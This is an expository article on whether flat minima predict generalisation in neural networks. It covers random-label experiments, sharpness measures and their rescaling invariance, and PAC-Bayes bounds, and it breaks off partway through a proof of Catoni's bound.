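# Flat minima, PAC-Bayes bounds and the prediction of generalisation

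## Generalisation, minima and what it means to predict test error

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's performance on data it was not trained on. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes these weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A network can fit its examples by memorising them, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that it will do well on new data. Researchers have therefore looked for a property of the trained network that predicts its performance on new data and can be computed without that data. One of the oldest candidates is flatness, which is how little the fit worsens when the weights change slightly. Theorems that link flatness to generalisation are usually PAC-Bayes bounds, which give guarantees about predictors drawn at random from a distribution over weights.

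### Two kinds of risk

A model has d weights (its parameters), which form a list of numbers w, and is trained on n examples. A loss function scores each prediction, with higher scores for worse predictions. The empirical risk, or training loss, L(w) is the average loss over the training sample. The population risk is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution that produced the sample. Practitioners don't know this distribution, so they can't compute the population risk exactly. They estimate it with the average loss on a test set of examples kept out of training. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average losses on the training and test sets are the training error and the test error.

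The generalisation gap is a model's error or loss on new data minus its error or loss on the training data. A model with a small gap can still be poor. A classifier that guesses at random, for example, has a gap near zero. But much of the work on large networks concerns networks with zero training error, for which the gap in error equals the error on new data.

### Why there are so many minima

We can picture the training loss as a surface over the space of weights, with L(w) as the height at the point w. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, estimates the slope from a few examples at a time and steps downhill until it settles near a low point, called a minimum.

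A network with more weights than training examples is overparameterised, and usually has a great many minima with zero training error. We can see why in a linear model, where each example gives one equation that the weights must satisfy. With one example and two weights, the equation might be w₁ + w₂ = 1, and every point on that line fits the example perfectly. In general, n examples and d weights give n equations in d unknowns, and if the equations are independent, the perfect solutions form a space of d − n dimensions.

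Nonlinear neural networks can also have more than enough weights to fit their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights, where k is the number of input features, can fit any labels on n distinct examples. Their network uses ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The construction orders the examples along one direction and sets one unit's threshold just below each of them. The lowest example activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so one can choose the output weights in that order to match each label exactly.

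Minima with zero training error do not all generalise. We can construct one that generalises badly by adding randomly labelled test images to the training set and training until the network fits everything. The resulting network has zero error on the original training set but performs at chance on the test set. Some property other than training loss must distinguish this solution from the ones that SGD finds in practice.

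### The random-label experiments

Limited capacity used to be the obvious explanation for good generalisation, because a model class too small to fit noise has to pick up real structure instead. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomising the labels of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained a small version of the Inception image network with 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 per example. With the true labels and no regularisation (measures to discourage overfitting), it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. With random labels, it still reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, which is chance. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore grew from about 14 points to about 90 with the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant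 factor.

The result also held at the larger scale of ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million images and a thousand classes. A network fitted 95.20% of random labels there. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only a fraction of the labels corrupted still fitted every label, and their test error rose steadily with that fraction.

Any bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture and n has the same value in both CIFAR-10 runs. It must be at least 90 points to be correct for random labels, so it is also at least 90 points for the true labels, where the real gap is 14. Bounds based on counting parameters are of this type. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 72 units in a fully connected first layer already make the classical bounds vacuous, meaning no better than "error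 is at most 100%".

One reply is that SGD reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express, so the effective capacity is low. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the random-label experiment refutes this. If the reachable set were small in the relevant sense, training error would have tracked test error, and both would have been high on random labels. Explicit regularisation does not save the capacity explanation either. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, data augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small part of the total accuracy.

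Parameter count is a poor measure of capacity. The family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, yet it can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen points. As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

Researchers disagree about how much theory has to change. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it has to change very little. A polynomial of degree 150 with heavier penalties on its higher-order terms can fit pure noise and still fit a sensible curve to structured data, and a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result. On this view, a soft preference among the solutions that fit is what matters. Sterkenburg and colleagues grant that such a preference exists, but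 object that calling the preferred solutions "simple" does not explain why they generalise. Both sides now focus on the particular solution that training selects rather than the size of the model class, and flatness is a property of that solution.

### The flat-minima hypothesis and its origin in description length

The flat-minima hypothesis is that flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, tend to have lower error on new data than sharp minima. Different measures of sharpness can disagree. The idea comes from work in the 1990s on description length, the number of bits it takes to write a network down. At a flat minimum one can round the weights coarsely without harm, so each weight takes fewer bits than at a sharp minimum, where the weights must be more precise. If networks with short descriptions overfit less, then so do networks at flat minima.

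In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, framed learning as sending a message. The sender and receiver both know the inputs, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and its remaining errors, from which the receiver can rebuild every output. The best network is the one that minimises the total length of the message. If the sender writes every weight to the same fine precision, the scheme reduces to ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp thought this wasted bits, because many weights need little precision, so they let each weight be a Gaussian distribution instead of a number. The description length of a weight is then the KL divergence, a measure of how far the learned distribution Q lies from a distribution P that both parties agreed on beforehand. A weight whose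 value makes no difference can keep Q equal to P, which adds nothing to the message length. The same KL term appears in PAC-Bayes bounds.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the link to flatness explicit in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, the forerunner of their journal article *Flat Minima* (1997). They considered the box around a given w within which all the weights can move at once while the training error stays below a tolerance. The number of bits needed to specify the weights is, up to a constant, minus the sum of the logarithms of the box's half-widths, so doubling one half-width saves one bit. Their algorithm minimised training error plus a multiple of this bit count. On a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where no method can get below 9.27% error, ten ordinary networks had errors 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained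 for flatness were at most 0.25 points above it. The evidence for flatness itself is weaker than it looks, because training for flatness also left only one hidden unit active in each network, and this smaller size might explain the improvement.

Why should short descriptions mean small gaps? Wilson gives a simple theorem of this kind. Fix a code before seeing the data, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every network in the code satisfies

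population error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where b is the length of that network's description in bits. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a guaranteed gap of 10 points requires b to be about 1,440. For the Inception network above, that is less than a thousandth of a bit per weight. Storing its weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers takes over 50 million bits and gives a "bound" of around 1,900%. So savings from coarse rounding would have to be enormous before this theorem had anything useful to offer.

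The theorem also leaves the choice of code open. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, a network with a short description in one code can have a long one in another, and the guarantee is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the code (or prior) chosen beforehand. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber presented it as an advantage that their method, unlike Hinton and van Camp's, did not depend on choosing a good prior over the weights. Much of the work on PAC-Bayes bounds concerns whether that choice can be avoided.

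Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026), in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, give a more geometrical argument, which is roughly that if the population loss is not too different from the training loss, a flat minimum should do well on both. If "not too different" meant that the two surfaces had nearly the same height everywhere, every minimum would generalise and flatness would be irrelevant. The argument has force when the population surface resembles the training surface shifted slightly sideways, because the same shift can leave the loss low at a minimum in a wide basin but raise it substantially at a minimum in a narrow one.

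Flatness cannot fully explain generalisation. Zhang and colleagues observed that all zero-loss solutions of a linear model have the same Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss), although some generalise far better than others. Annesi and colleagues still describe the evidence for the hypothesis as "mostly empirical and controversial". In their model, which they can solve mathematically, whether flatness goes with low error depends on the task and on the ratio of parameters to data, and in some classification settings flatter minima have higher error.

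### Four meanings of "predicts generalisation"

Part of the controversy comes from the word "predicts". It can refer to:

- a valid upper bound on the error;
- a bound that is numerically close to the error;
- a correct ranking of trained models;
- a quantity whose deliberate change alters test error.

Suppose an engineer trains four networks to zero training error and computes for each one two bounds, U and V, and a measure of sharpness, S. The bounds come from theorems that hold with high probability. All the figures are invented.

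| | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 4% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| Bound U | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Bound V | 18% | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| Sharpness S | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Both bounds are valid here. U is so loose that we learn little from it about the actual error, but it ranks the networks correctly. V is much tighter, but using it to choose a network would lead to the worst one. S ranks the networks mostly correctly, although it is not a bound.

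The standard way to score an ordering is a rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the numbers and looks only at their order. Kendall's version, written τ, goes through every pair of models and checks whether the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ runs from −1 when the order is reversed to 1 when it is perfect, and is about 0 for an unrelated measure. The four networks make six pairs. U has τ = 1 and V has τ = −1. S puts only the pair B and C in the wrong order, so its τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

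Suppose the networks differ in batch size, the number of examples SGD uses per step, and that larger batches raise both S and test error. The engineer retrains network D at the same batch size with a penalty on S. S drops from 0.9 to 0.3, but test error stays at 13%. S ranked the networks fairly well because batch size affected both S and test error, even though lowering S alone did not reduce test error.

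Existing measures can also succeed at one kind of prediction and fail at another. Dziugaite and Roy obtained valid bounds of 16 to 22% on a two-class version of MNIST, where the error on held-out data was around 3%. This was a real advance over vacuous bounds, but a gap that wide can hide most of the differences between good networks. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, cite weight-norm bounds that rise as the training set grows, even though the measured error falls. They also want a theory to get the trend right separately for changes of dataset, training-set size, architecture and optimiser. This is sensible because a measure can do well on one of these and badly on another, as the norm of the weights does. Among linear models that fit the same data, Zhang and colleagues found that deliberately bad solutions had much larger norms than the minimum-norm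 solution SGD tends to reach. But when they improved the image preprocessing on MNIST, the norm of the minimum-norm solution rose from about 220 to 390 and the test error halved.

A measure can also achieve a decent τ by capturing only network depth. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) considered a hypothetical measure that captures depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. Across their collection of trained networks, it would score τ = 0.362, which means ordering about 68% of pairs correctly. They then computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one training choice, such as batch size or width, and averaged the results over all seven choices they varied. This average was 0.11 for the depth measure.

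Even this controlled score is a correlation, and intervening directly on a measure has its own difficulties. Jiang and colleagues note that adding a measure to the training objective as a penalty can make optimisation harder. The measure may then never fall, which leaves the experiment inconclusive. SGD may also already keep the measure low, so the measure could matter a great deal even if the penalty brings no improvement.

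## Ways to measure flatness, and the rescaling problem

To measure flatness, we have to choose which changes to the weights to consider, how large to make them, and whether to take the average or the largest rise in training loss. Different choices can reverse which of two networks counts as flatter. A more serious problem is that most of the older measures can change enormously while the network's predictions stay exactly the same.

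### The main measures

Near a minimum w, a small change u to the weights raises the loss by about ½uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian. Its eigenvalues h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … ≥ h_d are the curvatures of the loss along d perpendicular directions. Sharpness can be measured by the largest eigenvalue, h₁, or by the trace, tr(H), which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. These measures can rank networks differently. Suppose one network with 1,000 weights has a single eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero, while another has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1. The first network is sharper by largest eigenvalue (100 against 1), but the second is sharper by trace (1,000 against 100).

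A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is impractical to compute in full. But we can approximate the product Hv for any vector v from two gradients, as [∇L(w + tv) − ∇L(w − tv)]/(2t) with a small t. Lanczos iteration estimates h₁ by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H, which makes the direction of greatest curvature dominate. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over vectors whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. The off-diagonal entries of H enter each product with random signs and average out, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries.

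Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a radius ρ:

max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + u) − L(w).

Researchers estimate worst-case sharpness by gradient ascent on the loss within a ball around the trained weights. The ascent can miss the highest point, so any error makes the estimate too low. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found that 20 steps of a self-tuning ascent method are typically enough. They also search for the worst perturbation separately for each small batch of training examples and average the results, which gives a value at least as large as the one from a single perturbation shared by all the data.

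Expected sharpness is the average rise under random noise:

E[L(w + u)] − L(w), with u drawn from N(0, s²I).

This is the easiest measure to estimate. One adds noise to the weights, records the loss, and averages over many draws.

Of the measures of flatness, the volume of the low-loss region is closest to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original idea. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the volume of the largest connected region around w in which the loss stays below L(w) + ε. A larger volume means a flatter minimum. Computing this volume in a million dimensions is infeasible, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) uses a related quantity, the probability P(f) that randomly initialised weights give the function f. The paper estimates P(f) from 10⁸ random draws of the weights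 for a network with seven binary inputs, and approximates it with a Gaussian process for image classifiers. P(f) includes weights from the whole space, so it is a property of the function and not of one particular minimum.

### Small and large perturbations

For small perturbations, expected and worst-case sharpness reduce to curvature. If g is the gradient at w, Taylor's theorem gives

L(w + u) ≈ L(w) + gᵀu + ½uᵀHu.

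Under N(0, s²I) noise, each weight gets an independent perturbation with mean 0 and variance s². The term gᵀu averages to zero. The last term is ½ΣH_ij u_i u_j, and u_i u_j averages s² when i = j and zero otherwise. So

expected sharpness ≈ (s²/2) tr(H).

At a minimum, the worst-case perturbation lies entirely along the direction of greatest curvature, so worst-case sharpness is about (ρ²/2)h₁. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that away from a minimum the gradient term dominates, and worst-case sharpness is about ρ‖g‖. Training often stops slightly short of a minimum, so at a small radius this measure may mostly reflect how far training had left to go.

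These approximations use only the curvature at w itself, and the loss surface can have a different shape further out. For example, the losses ½w² and 0.01(1 − cos 100w), each with a single weight w, both have a minimum at w = 0. The first is a broad bowl with curvature 1. The second is a ripple that has curvature 100 at w = 0 but never rises above 0.02. With noise of s = 0.001, the ripple's expected sharpness is about 100 times the bowl's. The order reverses at s = 1, where the bowl's expected sharpness is 0.5 and the ripple's is 0.01.

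For this reason, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, computed each measure both in the limit of tiny perturbations and at a finite scale. They found that the scale typically matters much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue, so a sharpness value is hard to interpret without the perturbation radius used to compute it.

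### The argument of Dinh and colleagues

In 2017 Dinh and colleagues argued that none of these measures could explain generalisation as it stood. Their main argument has four steps:

1. A network's error on new data depends only on the function it computes. Two sets of weights that give the same function therefore generalise equally well.
2. A ReLU unit satisfies ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for every α > 0. We can therefore multiply one layer's weights by α and divide the next layer's by α without changing the function.
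3. This rescaling does change the curvature. It divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, some α makes the largest eigenvalue and the trace as large as we like.
4. So for every minimum that generalises well, there is another that generalises exactly as well and is arbitrarily sharp.

Ignoring a few very large eigenvalues does not solve the rescaling problem, because a deep network has several layers to rescale. If the Hessian H has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen value.

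Worst-case sharpness fails for a different reason, which Dinh and colleagues show by shrinking the first layer until its norm equals the radius ρ. The ball around the new weights then contains a point where the first layer is all zeros and the network's output is constant, so the worst-case loss is at least that of the best constant predictor. The volume measure instead makes all minima with non-zero layers equally flat in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because each has a low-loss region of infinite volume. Dinh and colleagues found no such problem for a version of worst-case sharpness that searches only a random subspace of the weights.

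The rescaling argument disproves the claim that a network must be at a flat minimum to generalise well. It is weaker against the converse claim, that flat minima generalise well, because rescaling a plain ReLU network cannot make a minimum arbitrarily flat. If the two layers contribute T₁ and T₂ to the trace of the Hessian, rescaling by α changes the trace to T₁/α² + T₂α², which is always at least 2√(T₁T₂).

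Normalisation layers remove this protection. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so we can multiply the weights before it by any α and the network's output stays the same without adjusting other weights. The curvature of the loss with respect to those weights then falls as 1/α², however badly the network generalises. Any smooth change of coordinates can also alter the curvature. For example, recording a weight in units ten times larger multiplies the second derivative with respect to it by 100.

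### A two-weight example

The smallest network with the rescaling symmetry has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx from an input x. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, its squared-error loss is L = ½(ab − 1)². All weights with ab = 1 give zero loss and the same function, f(x) = x.

The second derivatives are b² with respect to a, a² with respect to b, and 2ab − 1 for the mixed derivative. At a solution, where ab = 1, the Hessian therefore has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), and its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve ab = 1, where the loss does not change. The largest eigenvalue and the trace are both a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

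The other measures behave as follows:

- Expected sharpness is exactly (s²/2)(a² + b²) + s⁴/2. With s = 0.1, it is 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1), a ratio of 50. With s = 10, the second term matters too, and the ratio is only about 2.
- Worst-case sharpness at radius 0.1 is about 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1). In the second case the ball reaches b = 0, where the network predicts zero for every input.
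- The low-loss region is a band around the curve ab = 1. Its area between a = 1 and a = A is proportional to ln A, so it grows without limit, and both points lie in the same band.

### Scaling the perturbation by the weights

A natural way to address the rescaling problem is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss over perturbations u that satisfy ‖u/|w|‖ ≤ ρ, where u/|w| is u with each entry divided by the size of its weight. For small perturbations, the adaptive Hessian, diag(|w|) H diag(|w|), replaces the ordinary Hessian H.

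In the example, the perturbed weights are a(1 + u₁) and b(1 + u₂). Their product is ab(1 + u₁)(1 + u₂), which depends on a and b only through ab. Adaptive sharpness is therefore the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) for every radius. At each solution, all four entries of the adaptive Hessian are 1, so its trace is 2.

The same reasoning covers any symmetry that multiplies individual weights by constants, including one that rescales a single neuron. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this covers the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers, though only approximately in transformers that use the smooth GELU unit instead of ReLU. Two practical details weaken the guarantee. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each |w| for numerical stability, which makes the invariance inexact for weights near zero. They also note that bias terms have a shift symmetry, which is a reason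 to leave the biases unscaled.

Adaptive sharpness can still change under other symmetries. In a transformer's attention layer, the scores depend on two weight matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the scores unchanged for any invertible matrix M. Adaptive sharpness is invariant to this replacement when M is diagonal, but generally not when M mixes the columns of the weight matrices.

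A trace scaled by weight size can differ between points that compute the same function, even when the plain trace is the same at both. For the predictor (p + q)x on the same training example, the ordinary Hessian is constant, with trace 2. The adaptive trace is p² + q², which is ½ at (½, ½) and 181 at (10, −9), although both points compute f(x) = x. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat scale invariance as desirable but not sufficient for a well-defined measure.

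### Normalised and relative flatness

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, let the noise level vary by layer and choose it by balancing two costs. Let ‖W_l‖ be the root of the sum of squared weights in layer l, and T_l that layer's share of the trace. For noise variance σ², they minimise

T_l σ² + λ‖W_l‖²/(2σ²).

The first term is the rise in loss, without the Taylor factor of ½, which only changes the result by a constant factor. The second comes from the KL divergence and falls as the noise grows, because noisier weights can be specified less precisely. The minimum total over σ² is proportional to ‖W_l‖√T_l, and summing this product over layers gives the matrix-normalised sharpness. In the example, each layer contributes |ab|, so the measure is 2 at every solution.

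A measure that uses one value per layer can still change when a rescaling affects a single neuron. Two copies of the small network side by side give the prediction a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. Suppose the training set has two examples with y = 1, one with inputs (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1), and all four weights are 1. Multiplying a₁ by 10 and dividing b₁ by 10 leaves the function the same but raises matrix-normalised sharpness about fivefold, because the large a₁ accounts for most of the first layer's norm, while the unchanged b₂ accounts for most of that layer's curvature.

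Tsuzuku and colleagues solve this by giving every row and column of each weight matrix its own noise scale and minimising the same total over all the scales. The resulting measure, normalised sharpness, does not change when whole layers or single neurons are rescaled. The minimisation has no simple closed form in general, but it is convex after a change of variables, so gradient descent can solve it.

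Petzka and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from perturbations of a layer's inputs. If the layer computes Wφ for features φ, then adding Aφ to the features has the same effect as adding WA to the weights. This leads to the relative flatness of that layer,

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ tr(H_s,s′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows of W, and H_s,s′ holds the second derivatives with respect to the weights in rows s and s′. Despite the name, a higher κ means a sharper minimum. With squared loss, κ for a one-output linear model is a constant times ‖w‖². It can therefore distinguish between solutions of a linear model that all have the same Hessian.

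In the two-weight example, κ for the second layer is b² × a² = 1 at every solution. Rescaling layers or most single neurons does not change κ, but rescaling the neurons that supply the chosen layer's inputs can. In the two-copy network, κ for the second layer is (b₁² + b₂²)(a₁² + a₂²)/2, which rises from 2 to 51 under the rescaling. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first dividing each feature by its spread over the training sample and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same amount. κ is then 2 both before and after the rescaling. The correction requires features that vary across the sample, so it would not work with the single training point of the first example.

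### Fisher and Rényi sharpness

Newer proposals aim for broader invariance or change the definition of sharpness. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) measure curvature relative to how much the network's predictions change. They treat the output as a probability distribution over y and use tr(G⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian of the loss and G is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ. At a minimum, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so the measure stays the same. In principle, this makes it invariant to far more than rescaling.

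The proof assumes that G has an inverse, but it has none when the network has a continuous symmetry. Moving along the curve ab = 1 does not change the predictions, so G is zero in that direction. Every ReLU network has such directions. If we treat the output of the two-weight network as a Gaussian with variance 1, G equals H at every solution, and leaving out the zero direction gives a sharpness of 1 everywhere. The same happens for any network that fits its training data exactly under squared loss, if we compute G on the training inputs. The measure then just counts the directions that affect the predictions, so it is of little use for comparing the flatness of minima. The experiments of Ahmed and colleagues use cross-entropy loss, where G and H can differ.

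In practice they use only the diagonals of the two matrices and add a small damping constant c, which gives ΣH_ii/(G_ii + c). They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant. With c = 0.01 it is 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1). These values are much closer together than 2 and 100.01, but they still differ even though both points give the same function.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose that the unevenness of the eigenvalues matters more than their size. For one layer, they divide each eigenvalue by the trace to get shares p_i that sum to 1. Rényi sharpness of order q is minus the Rényi entropy of these shares:

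−(1/(1 − q)) log Σ p_i^q.

Rényi sharpness is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, which cancels when each is expressed as a share of the layer's total. The shares must be computed within each layer because the multiplier differs between layers. Rescaling one neuron can still change the shares, as it does in the two-copy network. Unlike sharpness in the usual sense, Rényi sharpness does not depend on the overall size of the eigenvalues. A layer whose eigenvalues are all 1,000 has the same Rényi sharpness as one whose eigenvalues are all 1, although the same perturbation raises the loss a thousand times as much.

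Here are the values of the main measures for both test networks. In each pair of columns, the function is the same.

| Measure | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | Two copies, all weights 1 | Two copies, one neuron rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 | 2 | 51.0 |
| Adaptive Hessian trace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Matrix-normalised sharpness | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 14.28 |
| Normalised sharpness, λ = 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
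| Relative flatness κ, second layer, uncorrected | 1 | 1 | 2 | 51.0 |
| Damped diagonal Fisher sharpness, c = 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.50 | 3.92 | 3.29 |
| Rényi sharpness, second layer, q = 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.02 |

Classifiers have a further ambiguity that these tests do not cover. Multiplying the output layer by a constant above 1 makes a classifier more confident but does not change the labels it chooses. If the classifier already fits every training label, increasing the constant drives both the cross-entropy loss and adaptive sharpness towards zero. Ordinary training has a similar effect. In one run, Zhang, Reid and colleagues continued training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) after the training error had reached zero, and sharpness kept falling although the network's labels did not change. Tsuzuku and colleagues, and later Andriushchenko and colleagues, therefore also compute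 sharpness after dividing the outputs for each example by their standard deviation across classes.

### Whether training reaches unbalanced weights

Another defence of the plain measures is that training rarely produces weights as unbalanced as (10, 0.1). If so, the counterexamples have little bearing on the networks that people compare in practice.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues tested the effect of imposing the imbalance by hand. They trained a small ReLU network on 500 MNIST images, reached zero training error at epoch 140, and rescaled its weights by α = 5.9 at epoch 639. Sharpness spiked, then quickly fell back towards a typical value under further training. Gradients at the rescaled point were so steep that the next SGD steps moved the network away from its zero-error solution. It then recovered nearly the same function. In another run, sharpness spiked and decayed without any change in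 the function.

The two-weight example suggests why this happens, and when it might not. A gradient step of size η multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²e², where e = ab − 1 is the current error. At an exact solution e is zero, so the weights stop moving. With very small steps, the imbalance hardly changes even away from a solution. But gradient descent is unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so at (10, 0.1) any step size above about 0.02 amplifies a small disturbance. The error then grows, and unless the steps are so large that training diverges, the imbalance shrinks until the curvature is low enough for the weights to settle.

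The defence therefore depends on the training procedure. The rescaling experiment used one small network, and the sharpness it treats as typical reflects how that network was trained. Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that replacing SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, could change flatness a great deal with little effect on generalisation. So even if training avoids extreme imbalance, two networks may differ in plain sharpness because they were trained with different optimisers.

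## The PAC-Bayes theorem and what its prior may depend on

A PAC-Bayes bound gives a guarantee about new data, which a measure of sharpness alone does not. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a stated margin.

The idea is to start from a predictor that cannot have overfitted. Before seeing the training sample, we fix a distribution P over weights, the prior. A network drawn from P owes nothing to the sample, so its training loss is an unbiased estimate of its population risk. After training we would rather draw from another distribution Q, the posterior. The theorem extends the guarantee from P to Q, with a penalty that grows with the KL divergence

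KL(Q||P) = the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over w drawn from Q,

where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero when Q = P, and infinite if Q puts any probability where P puts none. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but as Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, point out, P is an analytical device. The training algorithm need not use it, and Q need not follow from it by Bayes' rule.

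### Three forms of the bound

Let R(w) be the population risk of the network with weights w, and let Q[L] and Q[R] be the averages of L(w) and R(w) over weights drawn from Q. We assume the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, each bound below holds for every Q at once, so we can choose Q after seeing the data.

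The square-root form, after McAllester, is

Q[R] ≤ Q[L] + √((KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

This version of the bound is the easiest to read and looks like the description-length theorem, with the KL divergence in place of b ln 2. McAllester's original version had slightly larger constants.

The Langford-Seeger form measures the gap between training loss and population risk differently. Let kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. Then

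kl(Q[L] || Q[R]) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

We invert this inequality numerically to get a bound on Q[R]. If c is the right-hand side, the bound is kl⁻¹(Q[L] | c), the largest p for which kl(Q[L]||p) ≤ c. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ 2(q − p)², turns the kl form into the square-root form, so the square-root form is never tighter.

The square-root and Langford-Seeger forms differ most when the training error is small. Take n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats. The square-root form adds 22.4 points to the training error, regardless of its size. The Langford-Seeger form adds 21.3 points at a training error of 50%, 18.3 points at 10%, and 9.5 points at zero. With zero training error, the Langford-Seeger bound reduces to 1 − e^(−c), or roughly c, so for a given KL divergence it shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. This makes it the natural choice for certifying networks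 that fit their training data. The square-root form is still useful during optimisation. Dziugaite and Roy minimised it because the inverted Langford-Seeger form has almost no gradient when the bound is close to 100%.

Catoni's linear form is

Q[R] ≤ Q[L] + λKL(Q||P) − λ ln δ + 1/(8nλ),

where λ > 0 is a temperature that we fix in advance. Because the KL divergence enters linearly, we can find the best Q exactly. The drawback is the choice of λ. The best value for a given Q is 1/√(8n(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))), which gives about the same number as the square-root form, but it depends on Q and hence on the data. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, describes the usual solution, which is to prove the bound for a short list of temperatures and pick the best one afterwards. If 1/λ runs through the powers of e from 1 to n, a sample of 50,000 needs 11 values, and allowing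 for the choice adds only ln 11, or 2.4, to the KL divergence. Catoni later proved a tighter bound that also has a free temperature. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) derives a version of it from the Langford-Seeger form that holds for all temperatures at once, for a small logarithmic cost.

### The proof, and the step that needs a fixed prior

To prove Catoni's form, let Δ(w) = R(w) − L(w) be the generalisation gap at w, and let E_S be the average over all the training samples we might have drawn.

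1. **Concentration.** Fix one w. Its training loss averages n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean R(w). Hoeffding's inequality then gives E_S[exp(Δ(w)/λ)] ≤ exp(1/(8nλ²)).
2. **Averaging over the prior.** This holds for every fixed w, so it also holds on average over w drawn from P. Since P is the same for every sample, we can swap the two averages. If Z is the average of exp(Δ(w)/λ) over P, then E_S[Z] ≤ exp(1/(8nλ²)).
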